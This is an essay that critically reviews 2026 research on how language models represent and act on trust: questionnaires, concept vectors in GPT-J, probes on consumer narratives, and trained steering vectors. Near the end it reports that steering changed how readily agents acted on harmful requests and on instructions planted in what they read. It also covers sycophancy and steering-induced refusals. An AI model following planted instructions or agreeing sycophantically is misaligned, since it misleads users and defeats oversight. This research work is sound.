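Questions about a specific behavior can predict it better than broad personality questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared the two kinds, asking, for example, whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. In people, they note, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behavior, while intentions reach about 0.47. Across 11 models, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior in tasks on risk,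 honesty and giving in to others' opinions, while the broad questions had essentially no predictive value.

The models in that comparison answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues separated the two, the link between answers and behavior held for honesty but not for giving in to others. A trust questionnaire that predicts behavior only while its answers remain in the prompt would be of little use to a company, because it would normally test a model in one session and use it in another.

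The same model can also interpret the word "trust" differently depending on its role. In a negotiation experiment from *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents based on a Gemini model rated their trust in an opponent that kept rejecting offers. Agents assigned to bargain hard gave it an average score of 0.315, often citing its predictability, while those in a general role gave it 0.226 and called it inflexible. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers gave all the agents the same definition of trust.

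A company that wants to know whether a model will delegate sensibly should ask it about the delegation itself, then check the answer against what the model does in a fresh session. For example, the company could ask whether the model would rehire a contractor who had missed two deadlines, and later give it that contractor's record among several others and see whom it hires.

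## Concept vectors: which theory of trust GPT-J resembles

Questionnaires and trust games measure only what a model writes. Debnath and colleagues instead examined the activations of GPT-J-6B, an open model, to find which of five human theories of trust they most resemble. The closest match was the theory of Castelfranchi and Falcone, in which trust consists of beliefs about the trustee's competence, willingness and predictability. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's theory was the weakest match by a wide margin. But this ranking depends heavily on the vectors for benevolence and risk, and there are good reasons to doubt that they measure those concepts.

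### From a theory to a vector

Debnath and colleagues first turned each theory into a list of five to ten concepts, such as competence, honesty and reputation. The lists overlap and together contain 20 different concepts.

For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories that show it and 100 that show its opposite. All the stories are about Katherine and Alice, two software engineers on the same team. Since Katherine can trust Alice without Alice trusting her, each concept has two versions, one for each direction. In a story showing Alice's willingness to help, she plans a team event because Katherine is too busy. In a story showing the opposite, Katherine asks for help with her software and Alice suggests contacting IT support.

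Debnath and colleagues then ran the stories through GPT-J and averaged its activations over the tokens in each story and over the 100 stories of each kind. They subtracted the average for the opposite stories from the average for the stories that show the concept. They did this at each of the 28 layers and averaged the results, which gave one vector of 4,096 numbers per concept.

With two numbers instead of 4,096, the stories in which Katherine trusts Alice might average (5, 4) and those in which she doesn't (2, 3). The concept vector for trust would be

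(5, 4) − (2, 3) = (3, 1).

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of stories share, such as the names and the office. Any consistent difference between them stays in the vector, even if it is unrelated to trust.

The method assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust, and people seem to see it that way. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) had 120 people rate how closely 96 words were related either to trust or to distrust. For trust between people, the two sets of ratings correlated at −0.95.

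### Cosine similarity and the threshold

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their length. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. To calculate it, one multiplies the vectors number by number, adds the products, and divides by the two lengths. If the vector for trust is (3, 1) and the one for competence is (3, −1), each has a length of √10, and their similarity is

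(3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) ÷ (√10 × √10) = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

Debnath and colleagues counted a concept as strongly aligned with trust if its similarity to trust exceeded 0.6. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions almost always have a similarity between −0.05 and 0.05, but nearly any two concepts would count as related by that standard. To set a stricter threshold, they made vectors for 30 other concepts, mostly emotions and attitudes such as happiness, patience, jealousy and fear, in both directions. About a fifth of the 1,770 pairs among these 60 vectors had a similarity above 0.6.

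### The published ranking

These are the similarities of the 20 concepts to "Katherine trusts Alice":

| Concept | Similarity | Theories that list it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.92 | Marsh, Mayer, McKnight, Castelfranchi |
| Experience | 0.90 | Marsh, Mayer |
| Reputation | 0.90 | Marsh, McKnight, Castelfranchi |
| Cooperation | 0.90 | Marsh, Mayer |
| Responsibility | 0.89 | McAllister |
| Willingness | 0.89 | Castelfranchi |
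| Ability | 0.86 | Mayer |
| Competence | 0.85 | Marsh, McAllister, McKnight, Castelfranchi |
| Commitment | 0.85 | Castelfranchi |
| Security | 0.81 | Castelfranchi |
| Reliability | 0.77 | McAllister, Castelfranchi |
| Honesty | 0.74 | Marsh, McKnight |
| Predictability | 0.71 | Mayer, McKnight, Castelfranchi |
| Performance | 0.66 | Marsh, McAllister |
| Integrity | 0.56 | Mayer |
| Fulfillment | 0.43 | Castelfranchi |
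| Expectation | 0.22 | Marsh, Mayer |
| Dependency | 0.18 | Marsh, McAllister, Castelfranchi |
| Benevolence | −0.14 | Mayer, McKnight |
| Risk | −0.85 | Mayer |

Debnath and colleagues ranked the theories by the average similarity of their concepts and by how many concepts exceeded the threshold:

| Theory | Average | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 0.730 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.697 | 7 of 9 |
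| McAllister | 0.670 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | 0.664 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer | 0.453 | 5 of 9 |

Castelfranchi's theory leads on both measures, but the second, which counts concepts above the threshold, favors theories with more concepts. McAllister's theory has only five concepts, so it could never have eight above the threshold. McKnight's theory has the largest share of its concepts above the threshold, at 83 per cent, followed by Castelfranchi's and McAllister's at 80 per cent each.

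### How much depends on two concepts

The averages are just as fragile. Without benevolence, McKnight's average similarity rises from the published 0.664 to 0.826, far above Castelfranchi's 0.730. Mayer's average rises from 0.453 to 0.725 without benevolence and risk.

| Theory | Published average | Without benevolence and risk | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKnight | 0.664 | 0.826 | 0.80 |
| Castelfranchi | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.83 |
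| Mayer | 0.453 | 0.725 | 0.71 |
| Marsh | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.85 |
| McAllister | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.77 |

The median, which a single extreme value hardly affects, puts Marsh's theory first.

Castelfranchi's lead evidently comes from what its list leaves out. The 18 concepts other than benevolence and risk have an average similarity of 0.724, almost the same as the 0.730 for Castelfranchi's list, so GPT-J does not associate trust especially strongly with the concepts in Castelfranchi's theory. Excluding a concept because it scored low would normally bias the comparison. Benevolence is central to Mayer's theory and is one of McKnight's trusting beliefs, so if GPT-J really separates it from trust, both theories should score lower.

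The result also depends on which words are in each list. Debnath and colleagues give two versions of Marsh's list, one containing reliability and the other performance. They calculated the published average from the version with performance. The version with reliability would average 0.710, which would cut Castelfranchi's lead from 0.033 to 0.021.

McAllister's list contains responsibility, competence, reliability, performance and dependency. None of these is about affection or care, although affect-based trust distinguishes McAllister's theory from the others. McKnight's list likewise has nothing that clearly represents institution-based trust. The scores of both theories therefore mainly reflect what they share with the other theories.

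Risk appears only in Mayer's list, but it belongs in at least two others. Perceived risk is part of Marsh's formula for the cooperation threshold. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, write that trust applies to any risky situation and that greater perceived risk requires greater trust. If Debnath and colleagues had included risk in Castelfranchi's list, the list's average would have been 0.587, below the published averages for Marsh, McAllister and McKnight.

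### Why benevolence and risk scored so low

Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't associate trust with benevolence and risk the way Mayer's theory does. At least for risk, the story prompts may offer another explanation. GPT-4o had to write about Katherine being "willing to take risk to help Alice", and about her being unwilling to. In Mayer's theory, the trustor risks being harmed by what the trustee does, for example when she gives the trustee sole control of an important project. A lifeguard who swims out to a drowning stranger takes a risk to help him, but she doesn't need to trust him. The stories therefore probably show Katherine's kindness or courage more than her trust.

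This still doesn't explain a similarity as low as −0.85. Alice's willingness to help Katherine had a similarity of +0.89 to trust, so its similarity to her willingness to take a risk to help can be no higher than about −0.50. It would be strange if the meanings of "willing to help" and "willing to take a risk to help" made their vectors in GPT-J near opposites.

One possible cause is the length of the stories. In many language models, the first token of a text produces far larger activations than the rest. Suppose the first token has an activation of 1,000 in one direction and the other tokens have almost none. The average in that direction is then about 50 for a story of 20 tokens and 40 for a story of 25. If the trusting stories had 20 tokens and the distrustful ones had 25, length alone would add 10 to the trust vector in that direction. If the risk-taking stories had 25 tokens and the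 cautious ones had 20, length would subtract 10 from the risk vector. The two vectors could then point in nearly opposite directions whatever the stories were about.

We don't know whether this happened in GPT-J, but Debnath and colleagues have published their data, so comparing the lengths should be easy. Other researchers avoid the problem by skipping the start of each text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) averaged activations only from the 50th token of each story onward in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that included the work on desperation and calm. A one-line story usually ends before the 50th token.

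The choice of opposite may also matter for benevolence. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites. They treat the pair as the unit because a concept's vector changes with the opposite it is contrasted with. GPT-4o contrasted Alice's kindness with spite, having her deliberately harm Katherine. Mayer and colleagues contrast benevolence with a profit motive, so a colleague who helps only when it benefits her would be closer to the opposite they had in mind.

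### Pleasant and unpleasant stories

The pleasantness of the stories explains most of the high scores more simply than any theory of trust does. Stories in which colleagues trust each other, cooperate and do good work are pleasant, and the opposite stories are unpleasant. The subtraction can't remove this difference, because pleasantness separates the two sets of stories as consistently as trust does. If every vector contains a large component for pleasantness, the vectors will all look similar.

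The earlier two-number example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the first number represents pleasantness. Trust (3, 1) and competence (3, −1) then have a similarity of 0.8. Removing the pleasantness they share changes trust to (0, 1) and competence to (0, −1), and their similarity becomes −1.

There is good evidence that vectors of this kind differ mainly in pleasantness. Sofroniew and colleagues used stories to make vectors for 171 emotions and found the direction along which the vectors differed most. The emotions' positions along it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of their pleasantness. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), van der Ben, Baur and colleagues found similar correlations in two small open models, 0.76 and 0.83 at the best layers. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports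 a median correlation of 0.90 over 21 combinations of models and materials, though with only six emotions.

The pattern extends beyond emotions. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that the bad-to-good scale contributes most to the main dimension of word meaning in every model tested, and that goodness is also the main dimension in people's ratings.

The threshold of 0.6 only partly guards against this. It is based on 60 vectors, half for positive concepts and half for negative ones, so 900 of the 1,770 pairs mix the two and probably have low or negative similarities. If all the pairs above 0.6 are among the other 870, about 41 per cent of those 870 pass the threshold. Two positive concepts would then have a fair chance of passing it without any particular connection.

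Fourteen of the 20 trust concepts (70 per cent) pass. This is some evidence that GPT-J relates them to trust more closely than it relates pleasant concepts in general, unless trust happens to be close to most pleasant concepts. A better test would compare competence, which scored 0.85, with happiness, patience and pride, for which Debnath and colleagues already have vectors. If patience also scored 0.85, we would learn little about trust from the score for competence.

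Pleasantness could also explain some of the low scores. Depending on a colleague isn't especially pleasant, and dependency scored 0.18. Stories about taking risks may mention danger or possible losses even when the act itself is kind. But pleasantness doesn't explain why benevolence had a similarity of −0.14 to trust, since kindness and spite should differ in pleasantness more than almost any other pair on the list. Either the trust vector contains much less pleasantness than the emotion studies suggest, or something else distorted the benevolence vector.

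Researchers can reduce the problem by removing what the vectors share. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average of all their emotion vectors from each one, then removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral texts. The second step removes features of ordinary writing but leaves pleasantness in place, so to isolate trust, a researcher would also have to estimate a direction for pleasantness from stories unrelated to trust and remove it.

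Another way is to write better pairs. Lasnier and colleagues, who also tested whether changing activations changes a model's decisions, had Claude Opus 5 write 2,000 pairs of replies to users, based on ability, benevolence and integrity. Both replies in a pair complete the user's request, and neither openly says whether the assistant trusts the user. The two replies therefore differ less in pleasantness than a story about a trusting colleague and a story about a suspicious one do.

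### GPT-4o's idea of trust

GPT-4o wrote the stories about trust, competence and benevolence between two colleagues, and GPT-J only processed them, so some of the similarities may reflect GPT-4o's associations. For example, if GPT-4o's stories about competence often end with Katherine relying on Alice's work, they will resemble its stories about trust. The prompts that Debnath and colleagues print include no instruction to keep other concepts out of a story or to avoid naming the concept.

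Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much the writer matters by having two models each read stories written by both. The correlation with pleasantness peaked between 0.72 and 0.83 regardless of the writer. The correlation with arousal, or how intense an emotion is, depended on the writer. It reached at most 0.21 in either model with stories by Apertus-8B, but 0.41 and 0.45 with stories by Gemma-4-E4B. The contrast between pleasant and unpleasant appears robust, while finer distinctions, such as those between the five theories, appear to depend on who wrote the stories.

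Scherbakov and colleagues provide some reassurance. They had two models write stories, made vectors from one model's stories, and tested them on the other's. The vectors ranked a story that showed the concept above one that showed its opposite more than 99 per cent of the time. But a vector can sort stories well even if its direction is imprecise. Vectors made from only eight stories on each side ranked the two kinds of story correctly 81 to 93 per cent of the time, yet two such vectors for the same concept, made from separate sets of stories, had a similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47.

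That similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories on each side. Debnath and colleagues used 100. If their vectors are about as stable, a trust vector made from new stories would have a similarity of roughly 0.9 to the original. The confidence vector, at 0.92, would then be about as similar to the original trust vector as the new trust vector is. The comparison is rough, since Scherbakov and colleagues used longer stories and newer models. But Debnath and colleagues give no margins of error, and a lead of 0.033 could easily disappear with new stories.

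### What a list of words leaves out

Even perfect vectors wouldn't show whether GPT-J follows a theory, because a theory also specifies how its concepts are related. Courage requires danger but isn't similar to it, and the same is true of trust and risk. In Mayer's theory, perceived risk discourages the trustor from acting, while trust leads the trustor to take risks. A single similarity score between "trust" and "risk" can't represent both relationships, and neither relationship implies that the score should be high.

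The score also doesn't reflect the direction of causes. Mayer and colleagues treat benevolence as a reason for trust. A theory in which kindness had no effect on trust would be very different, but it would get the same score if it used the same words.

Castelfranchi and Falcone would have particular reason to object to the method, because they argue against reducing trust to a single number. They point out that people act differently depending on which belief is in doubt. Ana may offer Ben training if she doubts his competence, but a bonus if she doubts his willingness. Averaging competence at 0.85 and willingness at 0.89 removes the distinction their theory is about.

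The vectors may not encode who trusts whom. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text and didn't stay attached to one character. A trust vector made in a similar way might respond to trust anywhere in a scene. Comparing the vectors for "Katherine trusts Alice" and "Alice trusts Katherine" would be a simple check. If their similarity is close to 1, the vectors contain little information about who trusts whom, and choosing the right direction of trust for each concept made little difference to the ranking.

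### A better test

Debnath and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model, that fixed vectors can't show how trust changes during a conversation, and that they still need to check their results against data on people. They chose GPT-J because researchers can freely read its activations, but it dates from 2021 and never had the training that turns a model into an assistant. They plan to study more open models.

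The most important gap is the lack of human data, because the study compares GPT-J with theories and not with people. Data from Jian and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Their participants rated "trustworthy", "honesty", "loyalty", "reliability" and "integrity" as the words most closely related to trust between people. In GPT-J, reliability ranks 11th of the 20 concepts, honesty 12th and integrity 15th. Confidence ranks first, although it was not among the participants' top five words. These rankings don't suggest a close match, but they don't prove that GPT-J differs from people either, because the participants judged single words and GPT-J was given stories.

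Jian and colleagues then had 30 people rate the similarity of every pair among 30 words, 15 positive and 15 negative, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had kept only the words with the strongest ratings, so the positive words included love and friendship but not competence. Each participant made 435 comparisons, which took one to two hours. Ten of the participants considered trust between people. The averages were fairly stable by the time the tenth participant finished.

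A new study could do the same with trust and the 20 concepts from the five theories, which make only 210 pairs. The researchers would calculate the similarity of each pair inside a model and correlate the results with the participants' ratings, as in representational similarity analysis. This would test whether the model arranges all the concepts as people do, including whether ability, benevolence and integrity are as distinct from one another as Mayer's theory implies. Correlating one half of the participants' ratings with the other half's would show how closely a model could be expected to match them.

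Larger studies have made comparisons of this kind for words in general. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared ratings of 766 words by 20 people and five models, and found that larger models came closer to the human arrangement of the words. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model activations with a survey of 1,750 Americans, who rated 360 words on scales such as "free–unfree". It left out the scale "trustworthy–untrustworthy" because it was too similar to "true–untrue". General surveys are evidently too coarse for comparing theories of trust, so researchers would need to collect their own ratings.

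A better test would use stories written by at least two models, with both sides of each pair matched for length and starting from the same situation. For risk, Katherine could give Alice sole control of a project on one side and keep a backup for herself on the other. Pleasant concepts with no special link to trust, such as patience, should go through the same procedure for comparison. It would also help to run the stories through a simple program that only measures how similar texts are. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that such a program would find much of the structure they saw in Claude's emotion vectors. If it also ranked the five theories as GPT-J does, the ranking would come from the stories, not from anything particular to GPT-J.

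None of this would be expensive. Scherbakov and colleagues paid about 48 cents to generate 2,000 stories for each pair of opposites, so stories for all 20 concepts would cost around $10. Researchers can also read the activations of much newer models than GPT-J. Lasnier and colleagues used six, including Qwen3.5-27B, released in 2026. The evidence that language models represent trust as people do would be much stronger if several such models arranged the concepts in the same way and that arrangement matched people's ratings better than a simple contrast between good and bad did.

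## Probing and steering: whether internal trust signals affect behaviour

Debnath and colleagues' vectors describe how GPT-J arranges its concepts, but they don't show whether that arrangement affects what GPT-J writes. Probes and steering come closer to answering this. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of a text, such as whether its author seems trustworthy, from a model's activations. Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs to see whether its behavior changes.

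### Information a model contains and information it uses

Suppose a model playing the trustor had only two activations. The first rises with how honest the trustee sounds and the second with how generous the model's persona is, and the amount the model sends depends only on the second. With activations of (4, 5), it sends $5. A probe could use the first activation to tell honest trustees from dishonest ones perfectly. But if a researcher raised that activation from 4 to 9, the model would still send $5, because it doesn't use that activation to decide how much to send.

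Steering can mislead too. If the researcher raised the second number from 5 to 8, the model would send $8, but she would have found its generosity, which she might mistake for trust in the trustee. An internal signal counts as trust only if it varies with the evidence about the trustee, which probes test, and also affects what the model does, which steering tests.

### Probes on 1,400 consumer narratives

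*Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) used probes to look for perceived trustworthiness in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The texts came from *The PEACE-Reviews dataset* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2023), for which 700 Americans each described one good and one bad experience with an expensive product or service. Readers rated how trustworthy each narrative seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. *Do You Trust Me?* counted the midpoint, 3, and anything above it as high trust.

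Yeo and colleagues asked each model whether a narrative seemed trustworthy, with "high" or "low" as the possible answers. At the last token before the answer, they recorded the output of every attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have 1,024 heads each, and Qwen2.5-7B has 784. They trained a separate probe for each head on 80 per cent of the narratives and tested it on the rest, about 280. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the head's output and converts it into a probability that readers rated the narrative high.

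They also tried more flexible probes, which are small neural networks, and fine-tuned the models, meaning that they trained them further on the readers' ratings. These are the percentages of correct classifications:

| Model | Best simple probe | Best flexible probe | Model itself | Model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5 (layer 24) | 64.8 (layer 16) | 56.8 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.8 (layer 25) | 65.5 (layer 2) | 56.1 | 63.3 |
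| Mistral-7B | 66.9 (layer 32) | 67.6 (layer 10) | 64.8 | 66.2 |

Llama may contain information that it doesn't use. Its best probe was right about ten percentage points more often than Llama itself. Fine-tuning closed the gap, perhaps by training Llama to use information it already had. Yeo and colleagues similarly conclude that fine-tuning sharpens distinctions the models already make.

No figure in the table exceeds 68 per cent, even for models trained on these ratings. This may be because readers differ in whom they believe, and no probe can predict the part of a rating that depends on who read the text.

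### How well a useless probe would do

To judge these accuracies, we need to know how many narratives readers rated high. Yeo and colleagues don't give this number, but their F1 scores reveal it. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct with the share of the relevant texts it finds. Qwen had an F1 score of 0.630 for low-trust narratives and 0.460 for high-trust ones, and the average, weighted by the size of the two groups, was 0.536. If w is the share of low-trust narratives, then

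0.630w + 0.460(1 − w) = 0.536,

which gives w = 0.45. The scores for the other two models give the same answer. About 55 per cent of the narratives therefore had high ratings, and a program that always answered "high" would be right 55 per cent of the time. Qwen and Llama barely beat it before fine-tuning.

A probe that labelled narratives at random, choosing "high" 55 per cent of the time, would be right 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5 per cent of the time on average. With 280 test narratives, the standard error is about 3 points. But Yeo and colleagues report the best head out of many. If 1,000 probes guessed independently, the best would typically score about 60 per cent, which is about 3.2 standard errors above the average. Probes that chose "high" more often would have a higher average score, but their scores would vary less, so the best would still score about 60 or 61 per cent.

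Qwen's best head, at 61.8 per cent, is therefore weak evidence. The results for Llama and Mistral are too high to be explained by this kind of luck, although picking the best head probably still inflates them by a few points. The locations of the best heads are also doubtful. When Yeo and colleagues switched to the flexible probes, the best layer moved from 24 to 16 in Llama, from 25 to 2 in Qwen and from 32 to 10 in Mistral. If one head really stood out, the best layer should have been about the same for both kinds of probe.

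Yeo and colleagues report no correction for searching so many heads. The usual correction is to shuffle the ratings among the narratives and repeat the whole search, including the choice of the best head. A hundred shuffles would show how high the best head scores by chance.

Their maps of activation differences need the same control. For each head, they compared the average size of the activations for high-trust and low-trust narratives, then divided every difference by the largest one in that model. Some head will therefore always show a difference of 1 or −1, even if the ratings are random.

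### What the probes may have read

A probe can beat chance without detecting trustworthiness. Half of the narratives describe good experiences and half describe bad ones, and readers may have found one kind more believable. If they gave high ratings to 71 per cent of the positive narratives and 39 per cent of the negative ones, a probe that detected only whether the experience was good would be right 66 per cent of the time. The real difference in ratings may be much smaller, in which case this would explain only part of the result. Testing the probes on positive and negative narratives separately would show whether they detect anything more than whether the experience was good.

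Each writer also contributed two narratives. If one were used for training and the other for testing, a probe could learn the writer's style from the first and recognize it in the second. That would raise its accuracy if readers tended to trust both of a writer's narratives or neither. Keeping each writer's narratives together, in either the training set or the test set, would prevent this.

The prompt makes it harder to say where the signal came from. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the models encode trust cues "without explicit supervision", because nobody had trained them on trust ratings. But they prompted the models to judge trustworthiness and probed the activations just before the answer, so the probes may have detected a judgment that the prompt elicited. A probe that still worked when the model was instructed to summarize the same narratives would be better evidence that the model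 encodes trustworthiness without being asked about it.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would measure only part of what Mayer and colleagues mean by trust. Yeo and colleagues describe perceived trustworthiness as reflecting judgments of sincerity, which is closest to integrity. A reader who finds a review sincere also takes no risk until she buys the product.

### Fairness, certainty and accountability

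Yeo and colleagues report that trustworthiness is most strongly associated with fairness, certainty and accountability, which they consider central to how people form trust online. Accountability here means how far the writers held themselves responsible for what happened. For evidence, they trained a separate probe for each quality to predict the writers' own ratings of their experience. The probes for fairness, certainty and accountability did well, and better than those for disgust and difficulty.

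This doesn't show that the models connect fairness with trust. The same activations can contain information about two unrelated things, such as the price of a product and the writer's mood. To show a connection, a researcher could train a probe on fairness and test whether it predicts trustworthiness, or check whether the weights of the fairness and trustworthiness probes point in similar directions.

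The comparison also relies on F1 scores, which depend heavily on how common a quality is. If a share p of the narratives has some quality, a program that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 2p ÷ (1 + p):

| Share of narratives with the quality | F1 score for always answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 55% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.89 |

Disgust was the dominant emotion in only 2 per cent of the narratives, so its low score may only mean that it was rare. Yeo and colleagues again counted ratings of 3 or more as high, so many other qualities were probably labelled high often. If the ratings ran from 1 to 7, as the 2023 paper describes, five of the seven possible answers counted as high. The best trust probes had F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.69. If these are scores for the "high" label, as seems likely, always answering "high" would have scored slightly better.

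### Two replies to the same claim

Lasnier and colleagues tested whether changing a model's activations changes how readily it acts on claims it can't verify. In each of their 2,000 pairs of replies, one reply shows trust in such a claim and the other doesn't.

In one conversation, the user asks how tightly to fasten the intake manifold bolts on a 2018 Camry, and the assistant says 13 newton-metres. The user then says the manufacturer has emailed an update giving 18. In the trusting reply, the assistant accepts the new figure, while in the distrusting one it recommends 18 if the updated sheet confirms it and 13 otherwise. Both replies help, but the trusting one gives the user the wrong torque if the email doesn't exist or covers a different engine.

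The conversations are based on 90 one-line outlines, 30 each for ability, benevolence and integrity. In the ability conversations, users claim expertise, say they have completed a necessary step, or supply figures that the assistant can't check. In the integrity conversations, the user's story changes, the user overrides the assistant's objection, or an earlier statement turns out to be wrong.

The benevolence conversations fit Mayer and colleagues' theory less well. Mayer and colleagues define benevolence as the trustee's good will towards the trustor, but few of these conversations give the assistant any evidence of how the user feels towards it. Some are about a third person, such as a neighbor the user wants to complain about. In others, the user wants to put most of their savings into one investment or resign without notice. Doubts about such a plan are mainly about the user's judgment,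 which is closer to ability.

Lasnier and colleagues trained on all the conversations together and don't report separate results for the three qualities. A useful extension would be to learn a vector from the ability conversations alone and test it on the integrity ones. If it worked equally well on both, the model would seem to have one general readiness to rely on people.

The pairs avoid some of the problems with the stories written for GPT-J. The trusting and distrusting replies are similar in length, averaging 165 and 174 words. In a check of 60 pairs, human judgments of which reply showed trust matched the intended answer 88 per cent of the time. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* suggests that choosing pairs carefully matters. It reports that steering a model along an honesty direction raised its rate of honest answers from 54 to 81 per cent on a test that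 instructs models to lie, and attributes this mainly to well-chosen contrasting examples.

### A vector that changes reliance

Debnath and colleagues calculated their vectors by subtracting averages. Lasnier and colleagues instead trained a vector for each layer, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. Training adjusts the vectors so that adding them makes the trusting reply more likely relative to the distrusting one, and subtracting them makes it less likely. For example, if the two replies were equally likely at first, then after successful training, adding the vectors might make the trusting reply three times as likely as the distrusting one, and subtracting them might make it a third as likely.

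The researchers tested six models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on conversations not used in training. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each steered reply with an unsteered one and chose the more trusting. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the steered reply wins, so 50 per cent means that steering had no effect. In all six models, the win rate rose steadily with steering strength, from low when the researchers subtracted the vectors to high when they added them.

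The judge agreed with human judgments on 78 per cent of 60 pairs of steered and unsteered replies, with a margin of error of 10 points. If its mistakes are random, they pull the win rates towards 50 per cent and make steering look weaker than it is. A consistent mistake would be more serious. For example, if the judge treats any confident reply as trusting, steering could seem to work when it might only make the replies more confident.

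Steering also shifted how readily the models, when working as agents, acted on harmful requests and on instructions planted in material they read.

These results show that researchers can use activations to control how much a model relies on unverified claims. They are weaker evidence about whether the model already had an internal representation of trust. Anthropic's researchers derived their vectors for desperation and calm from stories and then found that the vectors affected behavior, whereas Lasnier and colleagues trained theirs to affect behavior. Their success on similar conversations therefore shows only that suitable vectors exist. The effect on agents is more informative because the training conversations contained no agent tasks.

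### More than one direction

Lasnier and colleagues learned one set of vectors to add while the model read the user's message and another to add while it wrote its reply. Both sets changed the replies in much the same way, but they were nearly at right angles to each other in all six models, with cosine similarities from −0.06 to 0.17. If a model had a single trust signal, different ways of searching for it should find similar vectors. One set may change how the model processes the user's claim and the other how cautiously it words an answer, though the similarities alone can't confirm that.

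The vectors for different languages were much more alike. Lasnier and colleagues translated the conversations into Chinese, Spanish and French and learned a new set of vectors for Qwen3.5-9B from each translation. The vectors for any two languages had a similarity between 0.56 and 0.64. Average activations for ordinary text in these languages also resemble one another, with similarities of 0.61 to 0.76, but this cannot explain the overlap between the trust vectors, which are nearly at right angles to those averages.

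Part of the direction thus seems independent of language, but we can't tell how much without knowing how similar two English vectors would be, one from each half of the conversations. Changing the language would make almost no difference if that similarity were 0.65, but a large difference if it were 0.95. The translations also describe the same situations, so the vectors could share features of those situations as well as trust.

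The steering effect doesn't need every layer. In Qwen3.5-9B, Lasnier and colleagues added a penalty that favored using fewer layers. The effective number of layers, which equals the actual number when all contribute equally, fell from 28.5 to 12.2 for the user-message vectors and from 30.5 to 8.8 for the reply vectors, with little loss of effect. The remaining weight was mostly in a few middle and final layers. A stronger penalty weakened the steering and moved the win rates closer to 50 per cent.

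### Trust, sycophancy and refusal

In the conversation about the bolts, an assistant that agrees with users to please them would give the same reply as one that trusts them, because accepting the new figure means both agreeing with the user and relying on him. Lasnier and colleagues tried to limit this overlap between sycophancy and trust by keeping the request the same within each pair and checking by hand that both replies were helpful. They still list sycophancy and doubt among the things the vectors may capture, and leave separating them more finely to future work.

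Trust and sycophancy should lead to different behaviour when the assistant can check the user's claim. If a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54, an assistant that trusts the user still has no reason to agree, because it doesn't need the user for the answer. If the vectors made a model accept 54, they would be increasing its agreeableness.

Another test would use a claim that calls for caution. Suppose a user gives a measurement and adds that he may have held the tape crooked. An assistant that trusts him should believe the admission and suggest measuring again before he cuts the wood. Adding the trust vectors should therefore make that suggestion more common. If it became rarer, the vectors would be making the model more compliant rather than more trusting.

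Refusal is easier to separate from distrust, because neither reply in a pair refuses. Results on harmless agent tasks suggest that distrust and refusal overlap in some models but not in others. When Lasnier and colleagues steered most strongly towards distrust, Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate on these tasks rose from 0.8 to 13.3 per cent. OLMo-3-7B's refusal rate stayed at about 11 per cent, but its average score on the tasks fell from 30.3 to 7.2 per cent.

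Strong steering can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to trust. On a set of hard reasoning questions, Qwen3.5-9B answered 22.6 per cent correctly without steering, 13.3 per cent with the strongest steering towards distrust, and 15.1 per cent with the strongest steering towards trust. If trust alone were responsible, we would not expect steering in both directions to reduce accuracy. At moderate strengths, the average over four tests of general ability stayed within 2.7 points of the unsteered average. *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses the term entanglement for the unintended effects of safety methods on other behaviours, and argues that researchers need to measure them.

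### Trust or perceived risk

In Mayer and colleagues' theory, a trustor takes a risk when her trust exceeds the risk she perceives. An assistant might therefore accept the new figure for the bolts because its trust in the user is higher or because its perceived risk of engine damage is lower. The win rates fit both explanations. A researcher could ask the steered model how likely the manufacturer's email is to exist and how much harm a wrong figure would do. If steering changed only the second answer, the vectors would control perceived risk. This test would be easy to run but suggestive at best, because models' stated beliefs don't always match their decisions.

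Researchers could also test whether unsteered models use the same direction. They could give a model conversations with credible and less credible users, and measure how far its activations point along the trust vector in each. If this measurement predicted which users the model went on to believe, the vector would work as a probe. They could then remove that component from the activations. If the model stopped treating credible users differently from the others, this would be strong evidence that it normally relies on this signal to decide whom to believe.

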